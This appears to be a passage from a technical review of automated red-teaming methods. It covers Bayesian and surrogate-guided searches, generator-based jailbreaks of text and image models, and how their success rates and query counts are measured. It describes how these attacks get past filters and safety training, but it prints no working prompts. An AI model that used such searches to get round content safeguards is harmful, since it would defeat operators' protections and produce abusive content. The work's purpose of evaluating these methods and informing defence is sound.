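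Different measures of variety can give very different results. When *OpenRT* (2026) compared many attacks on one scale, Rainbow Teaming scored below 0.001 because its prompts for different harmful requests were almost identical. Rainbow Teaming instead aims to fill a grid with varied prompts, which may explain the low score. The paper also found no reliable link between variety and success. The Mousetrap attack succeeded 97.5% of the time against GPT-5.2 with a diversity score of only 0.174, while the more varied TreeAttack succeeded 11.0% of the time.

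### ProEval: finding failures and estimating how common they are

A search for failures deliberately picks inputs that are likely to fail, so its failure rate does not estimate how often the system fails in general. Huang and colleagues designed ProEval to find failures and estimate the overall failure rate with one Gaussian process, using a different rule to choose queries for each task.

Their surrogate starts with knowledge from earlier tests. Suppose $N$ other models have answered the same set of questions, and $y_i(x)$ is 1 if model $i$ failed on question $x$ and 0 if not. The covariance between two questions is

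$$k(x,x') = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i(x)-\bar y(x)\big]\big[y_i(x')-\bar y(x')\big],$$

where $\bar y(x)$ is the share of models that failed on $x$. If the other models tend to fail on the same two questions, a failure on one raises the predicted chance of failure on the other, however different their wording. For questions without such a record, ProEval uses text embeddings.

To estimate the average failure rate over $M$ questions, ProEval averages the surrogate's predictions for all of them, a method called Bayesian quadrature. It chooses the next question to reduce the variance of this average as much as possible. The reduction from asking question $x$ is

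$$\frac{\Big[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j} k_t(x_j, x)\Big]^2}{k_t(x,x)+\sigma^2},$$

where $k_t$ is the covariance after $t$ queries and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. Suppose nine of ten questions always succeed or fail together and the tenth is independent, with equal variances and no noise. Asking one of the nine removes almost 99% of the variance of the average, while asking the tenth removes about 1%. The rule favours questions whose results say a lot about the others, whether or not they are likely to be failures.

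Huang and colleagues tested this on Gemini 2.5 Flash with a budget of 1% of each question set. On StrategyQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the estimate was off by 1.1 percentage points, compared with an average of 6.2 for random sampling. On ToxicChat, a set of conversations with toxicity labels, the corresponding errors were 0.2 and 6.4 points. The safety tests measured whether the model agreed with human labels, not whether it produced anything harmful.

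ProEval reportedly needed 8 to 65 times fewer samples than its competitors, counting the smallest number that brought each method's estimate within one percentage point of the true rate. A tester who doesn't know the true rate can't tell when the estimate is that close, so the saving in practice may be smaller.

The prior can also mislead if the target fails in unusual ways. ProEval therefore groups models by the questions they get wrong, uses records only from the target's own group, and gives no estimate if that group has fewer than three models. In one experiment, a badly chosen pair of source models made the error up to 100 times as large.

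ProEval can also search for failures outside a fixed pool by generating new questions. It picks questions that the surrogate predicts the target will fail, gives them to a language model as examples, and prompts it to write a harder one. Because the new questions may resemble the examples too closely, a second version also assigns each new question a topic, favouring topics that have produced failures or that it has rarely tried. The table gives the percentage of questions written by Gemini 3 Pro that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered incorrectly.

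| How the writer gets its instructions | General knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 30.3 | 7.3 |
| Random examples | 22.3 | 6.3 |
| Examples chosen with the surrogate | 40.3 | 27.7 |
| Chosen examples and an assigned topic | 26.0 | 31.3 |

The second and third rows use the same form of instruction, so the large difference between them on both kinds of question comes from the choice of examples. The version with assigned topics did worse than unguided generation on general knowledge, although Huang and colleagues say that their methods consistently beat it. With five other models as the writer, this version beat unguided generation on both kinds of question.

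Huang and colleagues criticise Bayesian red teaming for forcing variety with a heuristic penalty, but they did not test their own method against it.

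## A case study: one success against an unknown image-generator defence

The attack score and the pool of 49 prompts in the earlier examples come from a search that Zhang and colleagues built to get forbidden pictures out of guarded image generators. They ran it against fourteen defence set-ups and one commercial product, without using any information about which defence was in place. Their premise is that earlier attacks assume a known type of defence and fail against other types.

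In a March 2025 version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues presented much the same search procedure mainly as a way to save queries, and their formal definition of the task covered only filters that block. In the December 2025 version, they added defences inside the model to the definition and made the unknown type of defence the central problem.

### The search from start to finish

For each forbidden request, a language model writes 49 indirect descriptions of the picture. The program sends five of them to the guarded generator and scores each result by CLIP similarity, or as 0 if it is blocked. If any of the five scores above 0.26, a threshold taken from the earlier attack SneakyPrompt, the search stops.

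Otherwise the program fits a Gaussian process to the five scores, using shortened text embeddings of the prompts, and sends whichever of the other 44 has the highest expected improvement. It refits the Gaussian process after each failure. The search ends when a score passes 0.26, when five queries in a row have not raised the best score, or when the pool is empty. The program then returns the best prompt it has tested, even if no score passed the threshold, so the judge can record a success after the search has failed.

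The stopping rule works poorly on targets that block all of the first few prompts. If a target blocks the first five prompts and then the next five, the search ends after ten queries, with 39 prompts untested.

### One score for every type of defence

Suppose three operators block images of umbrellas. The first checks prompts, the second checks finished pictures, and the third has erased umbrellas from the model. A tester sends the same unsuccessful prompt to all three. The first two return no image, so the score is 0. The third returns a picture of a walker in the rain with empty hands, which might score 0.17. In each case the surrogate receives a low score and predicts low scores for similar prompts, so the search moves elsewhere in the pool without needing to identify the defence.

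However, the surrogate learns different things in the three cases. Suppose five prompts score 0, 0, 0.19, 0.22 and 0.24, where a score of 0 means the prompt was blocked. About 98% of the variance in these scores comes from the difference between blocked and unblocked prompts, because the CLIP similarities of unblocked prompts are close together and well above 0. With a filter, the surrogate therefore mostly learns to predict blocks. A defence inside the model produces no blocks, so the surrogate fits the small differences between pictures.

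Using a single score also discards information. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks*, consider an attacker who does not know the number, type or order of the filters. They point out that rewording a prompt may get it past a text filter but make the picture more explicit, so that an image filter catches it instead. The score is 0 in both cases, so it does not show that the prompt passed the first filter. Their attack uses a language-model agent to guess which filter was triggered.

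*Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that such guesses help. Its search sorts each response into one of five outcomes, such as a refusal in words, a blacked-out picture or a harmless substitute, and keeps a running estimate of how the defence works. On the open generator SDXL, the search succeeded for 97.89% of targets with an average of 14.33 queries. Replacing the five outcomes with pass-or-fail signals lowered success to 84.21% and raised the average to 23.4 queries. Removing the estimate of the defence had a similar effect. However, this search rewrites its prompts as it goes, so it can use a diagnosis in a way that a search over 49 fixed prompts cannot.

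### Results by defence

Zhang and colleagues took 100 prompts in each of four categories (sexual, violent, disturbing and illegal content) from I2P, a public collection of risky prompts. They chose the prompts by hand because they wanted clearly unsafe requests, and a text classifier flagged only 44% of a random sample. The same classifier flagged 96% of the prompts they chose. It is also one of the defences in the experiment, so it would have blocked nearly all of these prompts in their original wording.

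The study tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 behind eight external set-ups and, separately, with six defences inside the model. The table gives the percentage of targets for which a multimodal language model judged the picture harmful, averaged over the four categories. It includes two of the six rival attacks, Ring-A-Bell (RAB) and SneakyPrompt. RAB tries to restore a concept that a developer has erased from the model. SneakyPrompt replaces sensitive words and learns from the target system's responses.

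| Defence | What it acts on | Zhang and colleagues | RAB | SneakyPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Prompt | 75 | 31 | 41 |
| Text classifier | Prompt | 82 | 5 | 55 |
| Latent Guard | Prompt | 93 | 86 | 75 |
| GuardT2I | Prompt | 82 | 53 | 15 |
| Image classifier | Picture | 90 | 86 | 88 |
| CLIP image filter | Picture | 89 | 79 | 84 |
| Stable Diffusion's own filter | Picture | 82 | 71 | 79 |
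| Text classifier and CLIP image filter | Both | 81 | 4 | 53 |
| SLD-Strong | Model | 74 | 88 | 66 |
| SLD-Max | Model | 60 | 75 | 60 |
| MACE | Model | 85 | 78 | 78 |
| Safree | Model | 87 | 95 | 77 |
| SafeGen-Strong | Model | 70 | 84 | 65 |
| SafeGen-Max | Model | 58 | 69 | 53 |

Against the text classifier, the search succeeded for 82% of targets, compared with 55% for SneakyPrompt, the next best attack, and 5% for RAB. RAB beat the search on five of the six defences inside the model, including SLD-Strong, where RAB succeeded for 88% of targets and the search for 74%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this pattern to how explicit the prompts are. RAB's prompts express the forbidden meaning strongly enough to revive it in a model that suppresses it, but a text filter easily detects the same meaning.

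The search averages 84% on the external set-ups and 72% on the internal defences, while RAB averages 52% and 82%. An attacker who knows that the defence is inside the model therefore gains about 10 points by choosing RAB, but one who guesses wrongly can lose far more. If the defence must be either the text classifier or SLD-Strong, RAB is the better choice only when the attacker is at least 85% sure that it is SLD-Strong. The search never fell below 58%, while RAB fell to 4% and SneakyPrompt to 15%.

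Even choosing the best of the six rivals separately for each defence would give an average of only about 75%, compared with 79% for the search. Knowing the defence might still help, because none of the rivals had been redesigned for the particular defence it was tested against. Some of the search's lead may also come from having more tries. It can test up to 49 prompts and return the best one, while all the rivals except SneakyPrompt send no queries to the target. Zhang and colleagues did not check this by giving those rivals several attempts.

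### How the judge and the filters affect the comparison

The judge in the table is InternVL2-8B, an open model that answers three yes-or-no questions about each picture. One is whether the picture shows the category in question, and the other two are about public safety and ethics in general. Two yes answers count as a success, so an eerie but permitted picture could count if the model answers yes to both general questions.

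Zhang and colleagues validated this judge, InternVL2-8B, only on pictures made from sensitive prompts. It flagged 89% to 92% of them, depending on the generator, with a set of four pictures counted as flagged if any one of them was. A judge that flagged everything would have scored 100%, so this test doesn't measure how often InternVL2-8B flags harmless pictures.

They also scored the attacks with conventional detectors, NudeNet for sexual content and Q16 for the other categories. With these detectors, the search still beats RAB on the text classifier, 80% to 4%, but RAB leads on SLD-Strong by only 70% to 69%. Over all six internal defences, the two attacks average 69% and 68%. So the evidence that RAB fails against text filters is strong, but the size of its lead on internal defences depends on how the outputs are scored.

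We can learn little about any of the attacks from the three image filters, because all seven attacks, including the search, succeeded against them for between 71% and 90% of targets. One reason is that some filters were not designed to detect most of the content. Zhang and colleagues compared their judge with the detector behind the CLIP image filter. On picture sets from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the detector recognised 78% of the sexual sets but only 4% of the violent ones, 2% of the disturbing ones and 12% of the illegal ones, so an attacker would hardly need to disguise anything in the last three categories.

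The same weakness affects the combined set-up, which Zhang and colleagues call their most challenging. Adding the CLIP image filter to the text classifier lowered the success rate from 82% to 81%. This is weak evidence against the conflict between layers that Wen and colleagues describe, because a second layer that blocks so little cannot create much conflict.

### Query counts, with and without the surrogate

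The search averaged 8 queries per successful attack against the word list, the text classifier and the combined set-up, 6 against GuardT2I, and 4 or 5 against the image filters, Latent Guard and SLD-Strong. SneakyPrompt needed 24 against the combined set-up, 20 against GuardT2I and 18 against SLD-Strong.

The averages are so low that the surrogate often had no part in the success. It is first used to choose a candidate at the sixth query, and an average of 4 is possible only if a good share of the runs ended within the first five. (The published pseudo-code sends all five before checking any score, but the program must check sooner, or the average could not be below 5.) Those early successes must be due to how the candidates were written.

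Zhang and colleagues measured the surrogate's contribution by comparing the search with one that tries the candidates one after another. They used the combined set-up and varied the number of initial queries.

| Version | Returned prompts that got past the defence (%) | Success (%) | Queries, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after another, no surrogate | 99 | 83 | 19 ± 19 |
| Surrogate after 1 query | 90 | 76 | 7 ± 5 |
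| Surrogate after 5 queries | 93 | 81 | 8 ± 5 |
| Surrogate after 9 queries | 96 | 82 | 10 ± 7 |
| Surrogate after 15 queries | 97 | 83 | 12 ± 9 |

The standard version, with five initial queries, saves 11 of 19 queries on average but lowers the success rate by 2 points. The surrogate may not account for the whole saving, because the two searches also seem to differ in when they stop. The surrogate version stops after five queries without progress, whereas Zhang and colleagues describe the other as brute force and mention no such rule.

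The stopping rule could explain most of the difference. A mean of 19 with a standard deviation of 19 would result if 71% of the runs ended after seven queries and 29% went through all 49. Stopping the long runs at ten queries, the earliest point the rule can act, would then lower the mean to about 8 without a surrogate. The real distribution may differ, and only a test of random choice with the same stopping rule could separate the rule's effect from the surrogate's.

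Stopping early also lowers the success rate. Apart from chance differences between runs, the search returns a blocked prompt only if every prompt it tried was blocked. This happened for about 7% of targets in the standard version and 1% in the brute-force version. So for roughly 6% of targets, the pool contained a prompt that would have passed, but the search stopped before reaching it. More initial queries delay the earliest possible stop, which may be why they raise the success rate.

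Zhang and colleagues chose five initial queries after seeing these results, and the combined set-up also appears in the main comparison. The search is therefore slightly tuned to a defence it is tested against. The choice changed the success rate by only a few points, so it can't explain the large differences between attacks.

Changing the language model that writes the candidates sometimes made more difference. Replacing the Llama model with a Qwen model lowered success by 1 point against the image classifier but by 16 points against GuardT2I.

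### DALL-E 3 and newer open models

DALL-E 3, a commercial generator that OpenAI released in 2023, combines refusals by ChatGPT, a blocklist, automatic prompt rewriting, a prompt classifier and an image classifier. Zhang and colleagues attacked it with 40 target prompts, ten from each category. The search obtained an image for 95% of the targets and had a 78% success rate as measured by the multimodal judge, with an average of 7 queries. SneakyPrompt reached 55% with 28 queries, and RAB reached 50%. The search's success rate was 63% when measured by the conventional detectors.

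The DALL-E 3 test comes closest to the study's premise of an unknown defence, since nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how the layers interact. But the 78% success rate comes from a small sample, 31 pictures out of 40, and has a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 88%. DALL-E 3 is also several product generations old.

The other fourteen set-ups all used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is even older. Zhang and colleagues sent the prompts that the search had found against the combined set-up, without further searching, to two newer open models behind the same filters. For violent content, the success rate barely changed, from 93% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 92% on Stable Diffusion 3 and 89% on FLUX. For sexual content, it fell from 75% to 50% and 43%. The text classifier receives the same prompts whichever generator is used, so it cannot have caused the drop. The image filter blocked more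 of the new images, and more of those it let through were harmless.

### Similarity as a stand-in for harm

The search maximises similarity to the forbidden request, while the judge assesses whether the picture is harmful. In *JANUS*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) criticise attacks that optimise such a proxy, because the winning prompt may still be blocked or produce a harmless picture. They list three conditions for a successful attack: the prompt gets past the filter, the picture resembles the request, and the picture is harmful. Zhang and colleagues' score covers the first two, since it comes from the guarded system and drops to 0 after a block. It doesn't measure harm, so a picture of a bloodless street fight may score well even if the request describes a bloody one.

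The score appears to contribute little near the point of success. When Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.22 to 0.30, the average number of queries doubled from 6 to 12. The success rate went from 78% to 81% as measured by the multimodal judge, and from 77% to 76% as measured by the detectors, so searching longer for a closer match did not reliably produce more harmful pictures. Zhang and colleagues attribute the harmful content to how the prompts are written, which the threshold does not affect.

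Expected improvement is also poorly suited to a pass-or-fail goal, but with a better acquisition function the search would still optimise for similarity. Adding a harm detector to the score would bring the search closer to what the judge measures, but it might then find pictures that the detector wrongly rates as harmful.

Whether a prompt succeeds also depends partly on chance. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX with different starting noise, only some runs produced explicit pictures. A recorded success therefore means that a prompt worked at least once.

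### The memory of earlier successes

The program keeps a memory of successful attacks and shows the language model the one most similar to the new request. Zhang and colleagues restrict this memory to attacks that finished before the current one, so a target's own result is never used as an example in attacking it. Their averages combine early and late targets, although late targets have more examples to draw on.

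Zhang and colleagues report no test with the memory removed, so its effect on the 82% or the 8 queries is unknown. When Yang and colleagues removed a similar memory from their own search, success on SDXL fell from 97.89% to 91.58%, and the average number of queries rose from 14.33 to 15.4. If the effect is similar here, the memory is helpful but not essential. An attacker who wants only one forbidden picture would start with the few examples supplied and might do somewhat worse than the averages suggest.

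### A rerun with much lower success rates

Yang and colleagues included Zhang and colleagues' method as one of the competing methods in their experiments. They tested 95 sexual prompts from I2P on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and used NudeNet to judge the images.

| Target | Zhang and colleagues' method (%) | RAB (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 24.21 | 4.21 |
| SLD | 3.16 | 9.47 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.11 | 13.68 |

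The search again does better against the text classifier and RAB again does better against SLD, but both succeed far less often. The restriction to sexual content explains only part of the gap. In Zhang and colleagues' own experiment, the search succeeded for 68% of sexual targets, as judged by NudeNet, against the same text classifier with an image filter added.

The two papers also disagree about other attacks. MMA-Diffusion, which uses a model's gradients to build prompts, succeeded for 7% of targets against the text classifier in Zhang and colleagues' experiment and for 42.11% in the rerun. In the rerun it equalled or beat Zhang and colleagues' method on all sixteen targets, so the claim that their search copes best with an unknown defence does not hold there. Differences in the prompts, in what NudeNet had to detect and in how each team set up its rivals' methods could all contribute.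 Each team was also presenting its own attack, and found that it did best overall.

Zhang and colleagues' method succeeded for 2 of 95 targets against Gemini 3 Pro. This is weak evidence that the model is robust, because Yang and colleagues' own search reached 70.52% on the same model.

### What a defender could detect

To explain why the prompts found by the search get past text filters, Zhang and colleagues asked four language models how likely each prompt was to contain sexual content. The average probability was 0.83 to 0.85 for plainly sexual prompts, 0.00 to 0.05 for harmless versions of them, and 0.35 to 0.47 for the prompts from the search. Zhang and colleagues interpret this last range as a sign that the search's prompts confuse the models.

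An operator could also use these probabilities as a warning signal. A filter that blocks at 0.5 would miss many of the attack prompts, but their average probability is far above that of the harmless ones. A lower threshold, or a closer check of the image whenever the prompt scores in the middle range, might catch a large share. Some would still get through because the probabilities vary widely from prompt to prompt. The harmless prompts in this test were also easy cases, because a language model had made them by removing the explicit parts of sexual prompts. Ordinary users also write ambiguous and figurative prompts, and the experiment does not measure how many of those a stricter filter would block.

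## Where the candidates come from, and how much the surrogate adds

A surrogate and an acquisition function can only choose among the inputs they receive. Selection affects how soon the search reaches a prompt that produces the forbidden picture, but if a pool of 49 prompts contains no such prompt, every selection rule fails.

Suppose a pool holds $n$ prompts, of which $m$ would succeed. In random order, the first success comes on average at query

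$$\frac{n+1}{m+1}.$$

Trying 49 prompts in random order gives the first success, on average, at query 25 if one prompt works, query 10 if four work and query 5 if nine work. A perfect selector needs one query, so a surrogate can save at most 24, 9 or 4 queries on average. It can save fewer queries when more of the candidates work.

### What each source can reach

| Source | What the search can reach | What it costs |
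|---|---|---|
| Fixed pool | Only the inputs on the list | Collecting or writing the list once |
| Combinations of fixed parts | Every pairing of the parts, however many there are | Two lists, and a model to turn each pairing into a prompt |
| Local edits | Close neighbours of the pool | Many surrogate predictions for each query |
| Continuous latent space | Whatever a decoder can turn back into text | Training or borrowing the decoder |
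| Trained generator | In principle any text, in practice what training has made likely | Hours of computing and, if it learns from the target, many queries |

Widening the source of candidates can matter more than searching it well. In Bayesian red teaming, for example, the fixed pool limited how well any selection rule could do, and word edits let the search exceed that limit. But a wider source can also contain a smaller share of successes, as with QROA's token strings, which are mostly gibberish.

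### Sampling without a surrogate

Amortised search does the expensive work once, when someone trains a generator, so that each new request needs only cheap samples. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) applies the idea to language models. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can produce a response to a prompt but has no direct way to do the reverse. A diffusion language model starts with a blank text and fills it in over many steps, in any order. It can therefore also propose prompts that would plausibly come before a given response. The attacker generates them without contacting the target and can send the same prompts to every target. (The paper calls the diffusion model a surrogate, but it supplies candidates and does not predict scores.)

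Let $\alpha$ be the probability that one sample from the generator succeeds. If the samples are independent, all $N$ of them fail with probability $(1-\alpha)^N$, so

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-\alpha)^N.$$

If each prompt from a generator succeeds independently with probability $\alpha = 0.05$, a pool of $N = 20$ prompts contains at least one success with probability $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$. This is also an upper limit on how often selecting from the pool can succeed, because the other 36% of pools contain no success for an acquisition function to find.

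Selection can raise the success rate only if the budget is smaller than the pool. The table compares six random queries with perfect selection from a pool of 22.

| $\alpha$ | Six random queries | Perfect selection from 22 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 26% | 68% |
| 0.3 | 88% | almost 100% |

A surrogate can help most in the middle row. At $\alpha = 0.3$, five random initial queries include at least one success 83% of the time, before the surrogate has chosen anything. At $\alpha = 0.001$, the pool usually contains no successful candidate, and the scores are likely to be uniformly bad, leaving the surrogate little to learn from. A surrogate is also unnecessary if queries are cheap enough for the tester to send the whole pool.

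The formula can overstate success when a study averages $\alpha$ over requests that vary in difficulty. Suppose half the requests have $\alpha = 0.10$ and the other half have $\alpha = 0$. The average is still 0.05, but 20 samples succeed for only 44% of requests. More sampling helps only with the first half.

The experiments used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, with 2,000 samples for each and no search against the target. On three ordinary open models, at least one sample worked for every request. On three versions of Llama 3 8B with extra training against attacks, the success rates were 100%, 98% and 88%. On the version with the 88% rate, GCG reached 1% and Best-of-N, which makes random character-level changes to the request, reached 2%. With 100 samples per request, the attack succeeded for 53% of requests to ChatGPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, compared with 13% for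 Best-of-N.

These results support the idea that a good source of candidates can replace a search, but not the paper's claim that the number of samples required is modest. If every request were equally hard, 88% success with 2,000 samples would imply a per-sample success rate $\alpha$ of about 0.1%, and 20 samples would succeed only about 2% of the time. The efficiency comparison also leaves out running the target, which is the main constraint for an attacker who pays for each query or has a limited number of them.

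Counting the best of 2,000 responses also magnifies the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand would record a success for 86% of requests even if the target never produced a harmful response. Best-of-N, which is also scored on its best attempt, reached only 2% on the hardest model, so false alarms probably don't explain the whole result. The ranking of the attacks also held with a second judge.

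Safety training works against this attack by reducing $\alpha$. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* cites later work in which training a target on prompts from a diffusion model substantially reduced the attack's success. The paper also found that instruction-tuned diffusion models make poor attackers, and suggests that developers release only the tuned versions.

### GASP: updating the source during the search

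*GASP* (Basani and Zhang, 2024; published at NeurIPS 2025) combines a generator with a Gaussian process and uses the search results to improve the generator. Like QROA, it searches for suffixes to add to a harmful request, but its suffixes are readable sentences.

For each request, a language model writes 20 to 25 suffixes. The program converts them to vectors using the same model's internal states, tests two at random and fits a Gaussian process to the scores. It then chooses further suffixes by expected improvement, with a budget of about six queries. A second language model scores each response on 21 questions about harm. During training, the program also uses the ranking to make the generator more likely to write suffixes like the successful ones.

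The published procedure evaluates the acquisition function only at the vectors of suffixes already written, so each search chooses from a small pool, although Basani and Zhang describe it as exploring a continuous latent space. The method reaches new text only when the generator writes a new pool.

The main test used 100 new harmful requests and five open models. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded according to StrongREJECT, a judge not used to guide the search. "Best rival" is whichever of six other attacks did best on each model.

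| Target | GASP, one attempt | Best rival, one attempt | GASP, ten attempts | AdvPrompter, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 56 | 67 (TAP) | 84 | 71 |
| Falcon 7B | 53 | 98 (TAP) | 99 | 92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 58 (ICA) | 31 | 13 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9 | 54 (AutoDAN) | 34 | 8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 15 | 17 (GCG) | 31 | 4 |

Basani and Zhang say that GASP surpasses earlier attacks, but with one attempt per attack, it did not come first on any of the five models by this judge's scores. With ten attempts, GASP beat the trained generator AdvPrompter, the only rival they tested at that number, on every model. On HarmBench, another set of requests, the two were about level, at 72% and 76% on Mistral and 38% and 39% on Llama 2. An "attempt" also means different things for different attacks. TAP refines its prompt over several rounds with the target, and GASP's published procedure runs its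 search against the target before returning a suffix.

The ten-attempt results also show how much requests differ in difficulty. AdvPrompter succeeded on the first attempt for 48% of requests to Mistral. If every request had that chance on every attempt, more than 99% would succeed within ten attempts, but only 71% did.

Measured success also depends on the judge. GASP's ten-attempt success rates on the three Llama models were 64% to 71% under the scoring system that guided its search, about twice the rates from StrongREJECT. Basani and Zhang argue that StrongREJECT misses subtle harm. Another possible reason is that the search overfitted to its own judge.

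With ten attempts, GASP also succeeded for 40% to 47% of requests to three OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, and 32% to 59% of requests to four Anthropic models. All seven models are now old, and the newest Anthropic model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The attack sent each OpenAI model between 1,664 and 2,376 requests. Basani and Zhang also tested GASP against five defences on Mistral and Falcon, where it succeeded up to 86% of the time with ten attempts. With a single attempt against SafeDecoding, which favours cautious words as the model writes, it succeeded only 9% to 12% of the time.

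The ablations leave the surrogate's contribution unclear. Success fell when Basani and Zhang removed the search, but by their description, this test also removed the generator updates. Smaller query budgets also lowered success, as they would with random selection. Expected improvement did better than two other acquisition functions, which suggests that the choice of suffix matters somewhat. The ablations don't include a control that picks six suffixes at random from the same list. If three of 22 suffixes work, a random pick would include at least one of them 64% of the time.

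### Learning which combinations to try

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of selection alone. It uses a public collection of 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics for disguising them, which gives about 672 million pairs of one request and one tactic. An earlier system, WildTeaming, picks pairs at random and has a language model turn each one into an attack. Zymet and colleagues keep the same collection and language model but learn which pairs to pick.

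Before each query, the program draws 500 random combinations. A small neural network with 2,201 parameters predicts each combination's score and the uncertainty of that prediction. The program picks one by Thompson sampling, sends the resulting attack and updates the network with the judge's verdict. It never reuses a combination that has worked, so the network has to learn what successful combinations have in common.

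Each run made 10,000 queries. The table gives the success rate, followed in brackets by the number of different harmful requests among the successes. The cautious setting explores more and the aggressive one exploits more.

| Target | Random choice | Cautious learner | Aggressive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.2% (2,408) | 36.3% (3,021) | 56.7% (2,613) |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.8% (864) | 15.5% (1,321) | 45.0% (1,052) |
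| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3% (1,763) | 24.7% (2,240) | 55.8% (1,900) |

In the aggressive setting, selection made the success rate 2.3 to 5.1 times as high, but it increased variety much less. On Llama 3 70B, the aggressive learner had five times as many successes as random choice but covered only 22% more requests. The cautious learner had far fewer successes than the aggressive one but covered more requests on all three targets.

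The program selects the request as well as the tactic, so part of the gain comes from choosing easier requests. The aggressive learner narrowed its range of requests but hardly narrowed its range of tactics. Zymet and colleagues infer from this that the targets guard against particular subjects rather than particular disguises. An attacker who wants one specific answer would not get this part of the gain, because they cannot switch to an easier subject.

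A further test fixed the request and let the trained network choose only the tactic. With up to 150 attempts per request, the attack eventually succeeded on 100% of 400 HarmBench requests against Mistral and 93.4% against Llama 3 70B. The test did not include a comparison with randomly chosen tactics, so it provides little evidence about the value of the network's selection. If all requests were equally hard, a 1.8% chance of success per attempt would be enough to reach 93.4% in 150 attempts.

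Some of what the network learns transfers to other targets. After training on Mistral, the aggressive version succeeded in 25.4% of attempts on Llama 3 70B without further training, compared with 8.8% for random choice. An attacker could therefore train the selector on an open model and start with a better ranking on the real target.

Without that head start, learning helps only in a long campaign, such as one that needs thousands of failures. A tester who needs a single failure of any kind has little reason to use the learner, because even on Llama 3 70B, random choice produces a first success after about 11 queries on average, when the network has almost no data to learn from.

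### Generators trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning builds the selection into the generator. An attacking model writes a prompt, the target responds, and a classifier scores the response. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of prompt more likely. This effectively raises $\alpha$, but it can do so by repeating the same successful attack.

*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) found this repetition even with GFlowNets, a training method that aims to produce prompts in proportion to their scores instead of concentrating on the best. One attacker kept returning to variations on a single privacy violation. The paper's remedy is to train the target to refuse the prompts found so far, restart the attacker from its original state and repeat. The easy prompts then no longer receive a reward, so the new attacker has to find different ones. This requires retraining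 the target, so the method suits the target's owner and not an outsider.

To compare the two methods, Yun and colleagues hardened a target with 1,024 prompts from one method and attacked it with the other. Prompts from the adaptive method succeeded 31.28% of the time against a target hardened with prompts from the ordinary GFlowNet, while the ordinary GFlowNet's prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time against a target hardened with the adaptive method's. Both methods received the same number of scored queries, and the extra training of the target added 6% to a run of about 22 hours. The 31.28% shows how much the ordinary method had missed, which makes it more informative than the paper's reported improvement of more than 400 times, a ratio between the success rates of two different attacks on two different targets.

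The starting model also affects how often the prompts succeed and how varied they are. When Yun and colleagues replaced their 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen attacker with a Llama model about twice the size, the share of prompts that drew a harmful response rose from 87% to 97%. But the prompts became less varied, with the average distance between their embeddings falling from 0.78 to 0.65.

Loss of variety also affects newer methods. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains attackers that read each reply before writing the next message and receive a score for each turn. The attackers worked well against models they had not trained on. However, training alongside a defender tended to make their attacks more alike, and two recent remedies did not solve the problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that removing a model's safety training does not automatically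 make it a good attacker.

### Separating generation from selection

Both a better source and better selection can produce large gains. In the ChatGPT-5 experiment, neither attack learned from the responses, and both had 100 attempts per request. If all requests were equally hard, success rates of 53% and 13% would imply chances per attempt of about 0.75% and 0.14%. Changing the source would then have multiplied the chance by about five, close to the largest gain that Zymet and colleagues obtained from selection. This comparison is rough because the targets and judges differ.

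However, the gain from selection came over 10,000 queries, while the better source helped from the first query. For a short attack on one specific request, the evidence therefore favours using a better source. The study with 49 candidates also supports this, since changing the model that wrote them sometimes affected the success rate more than adding the surrogate did. Learned selection is clearly useful in long campaigns to collect many failures, where using it to improve the source, as Basani and Zhang attempt, may give the best results.

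A direct test of how much the surrogate adds would pair each of two generators with a random and a learned selection rule, under the same budget and stopping rule. None of these studies reports such a test. A red team could run one on fixed pools by sending every candidate to the target once, storing the scores and replaying each selection rule on them. For 100 requests with 49 candidates each, that takes 4,900 queries per generator, and the team can then compare any number of selection rules without querying the target again. If the target's responses vary by chance, the team would need to send each candidate several times.

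## What a query costs, and how to count it

Query efficiency is the number of queries an attacker spends for each success. Suppose an attacker tries $n$ targets and sends $q_i$ queries for target $i$, whether or not the attempt succeeds. If $Q_0$ is the number of queries spent outside these attempts, for example on tuning the attack, and $S$ is the number of successes, the cost of a success is

$$\bar q = \frac{Q_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i}{S}.$$

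The umbrella tester from the first section sent 3, 5, 2 and 6 queries for the four objects that appeared and 10 for the one that did not. The successful attempts averaged 4 queries, but including the failed one gives 26 queries for four successes, or 6.5 per success. If the tester had first used 100 queries to try out versions of the attack, the total would have been 31.5 per success. Over 500 objects with the same success rate, those 100 queries would add only 0.25 per success.

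### What published counts may leave out

Including failed runs can change a query count the most. If an attack breaks 80 of 100 targets with an average of 8 queries and uses 49 on each of the others, a paper that averages over successes reports 8, but the attack used about 20 queries per success in total. A small query budget also keeps the average over successes low, because no success can take more queries than the budget allows.

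Initial samples are the queries a search sends before its surrogate can make a prediction. If five of a search's eight queries are initial samples, counting from the surrogate's first choice would give only three.

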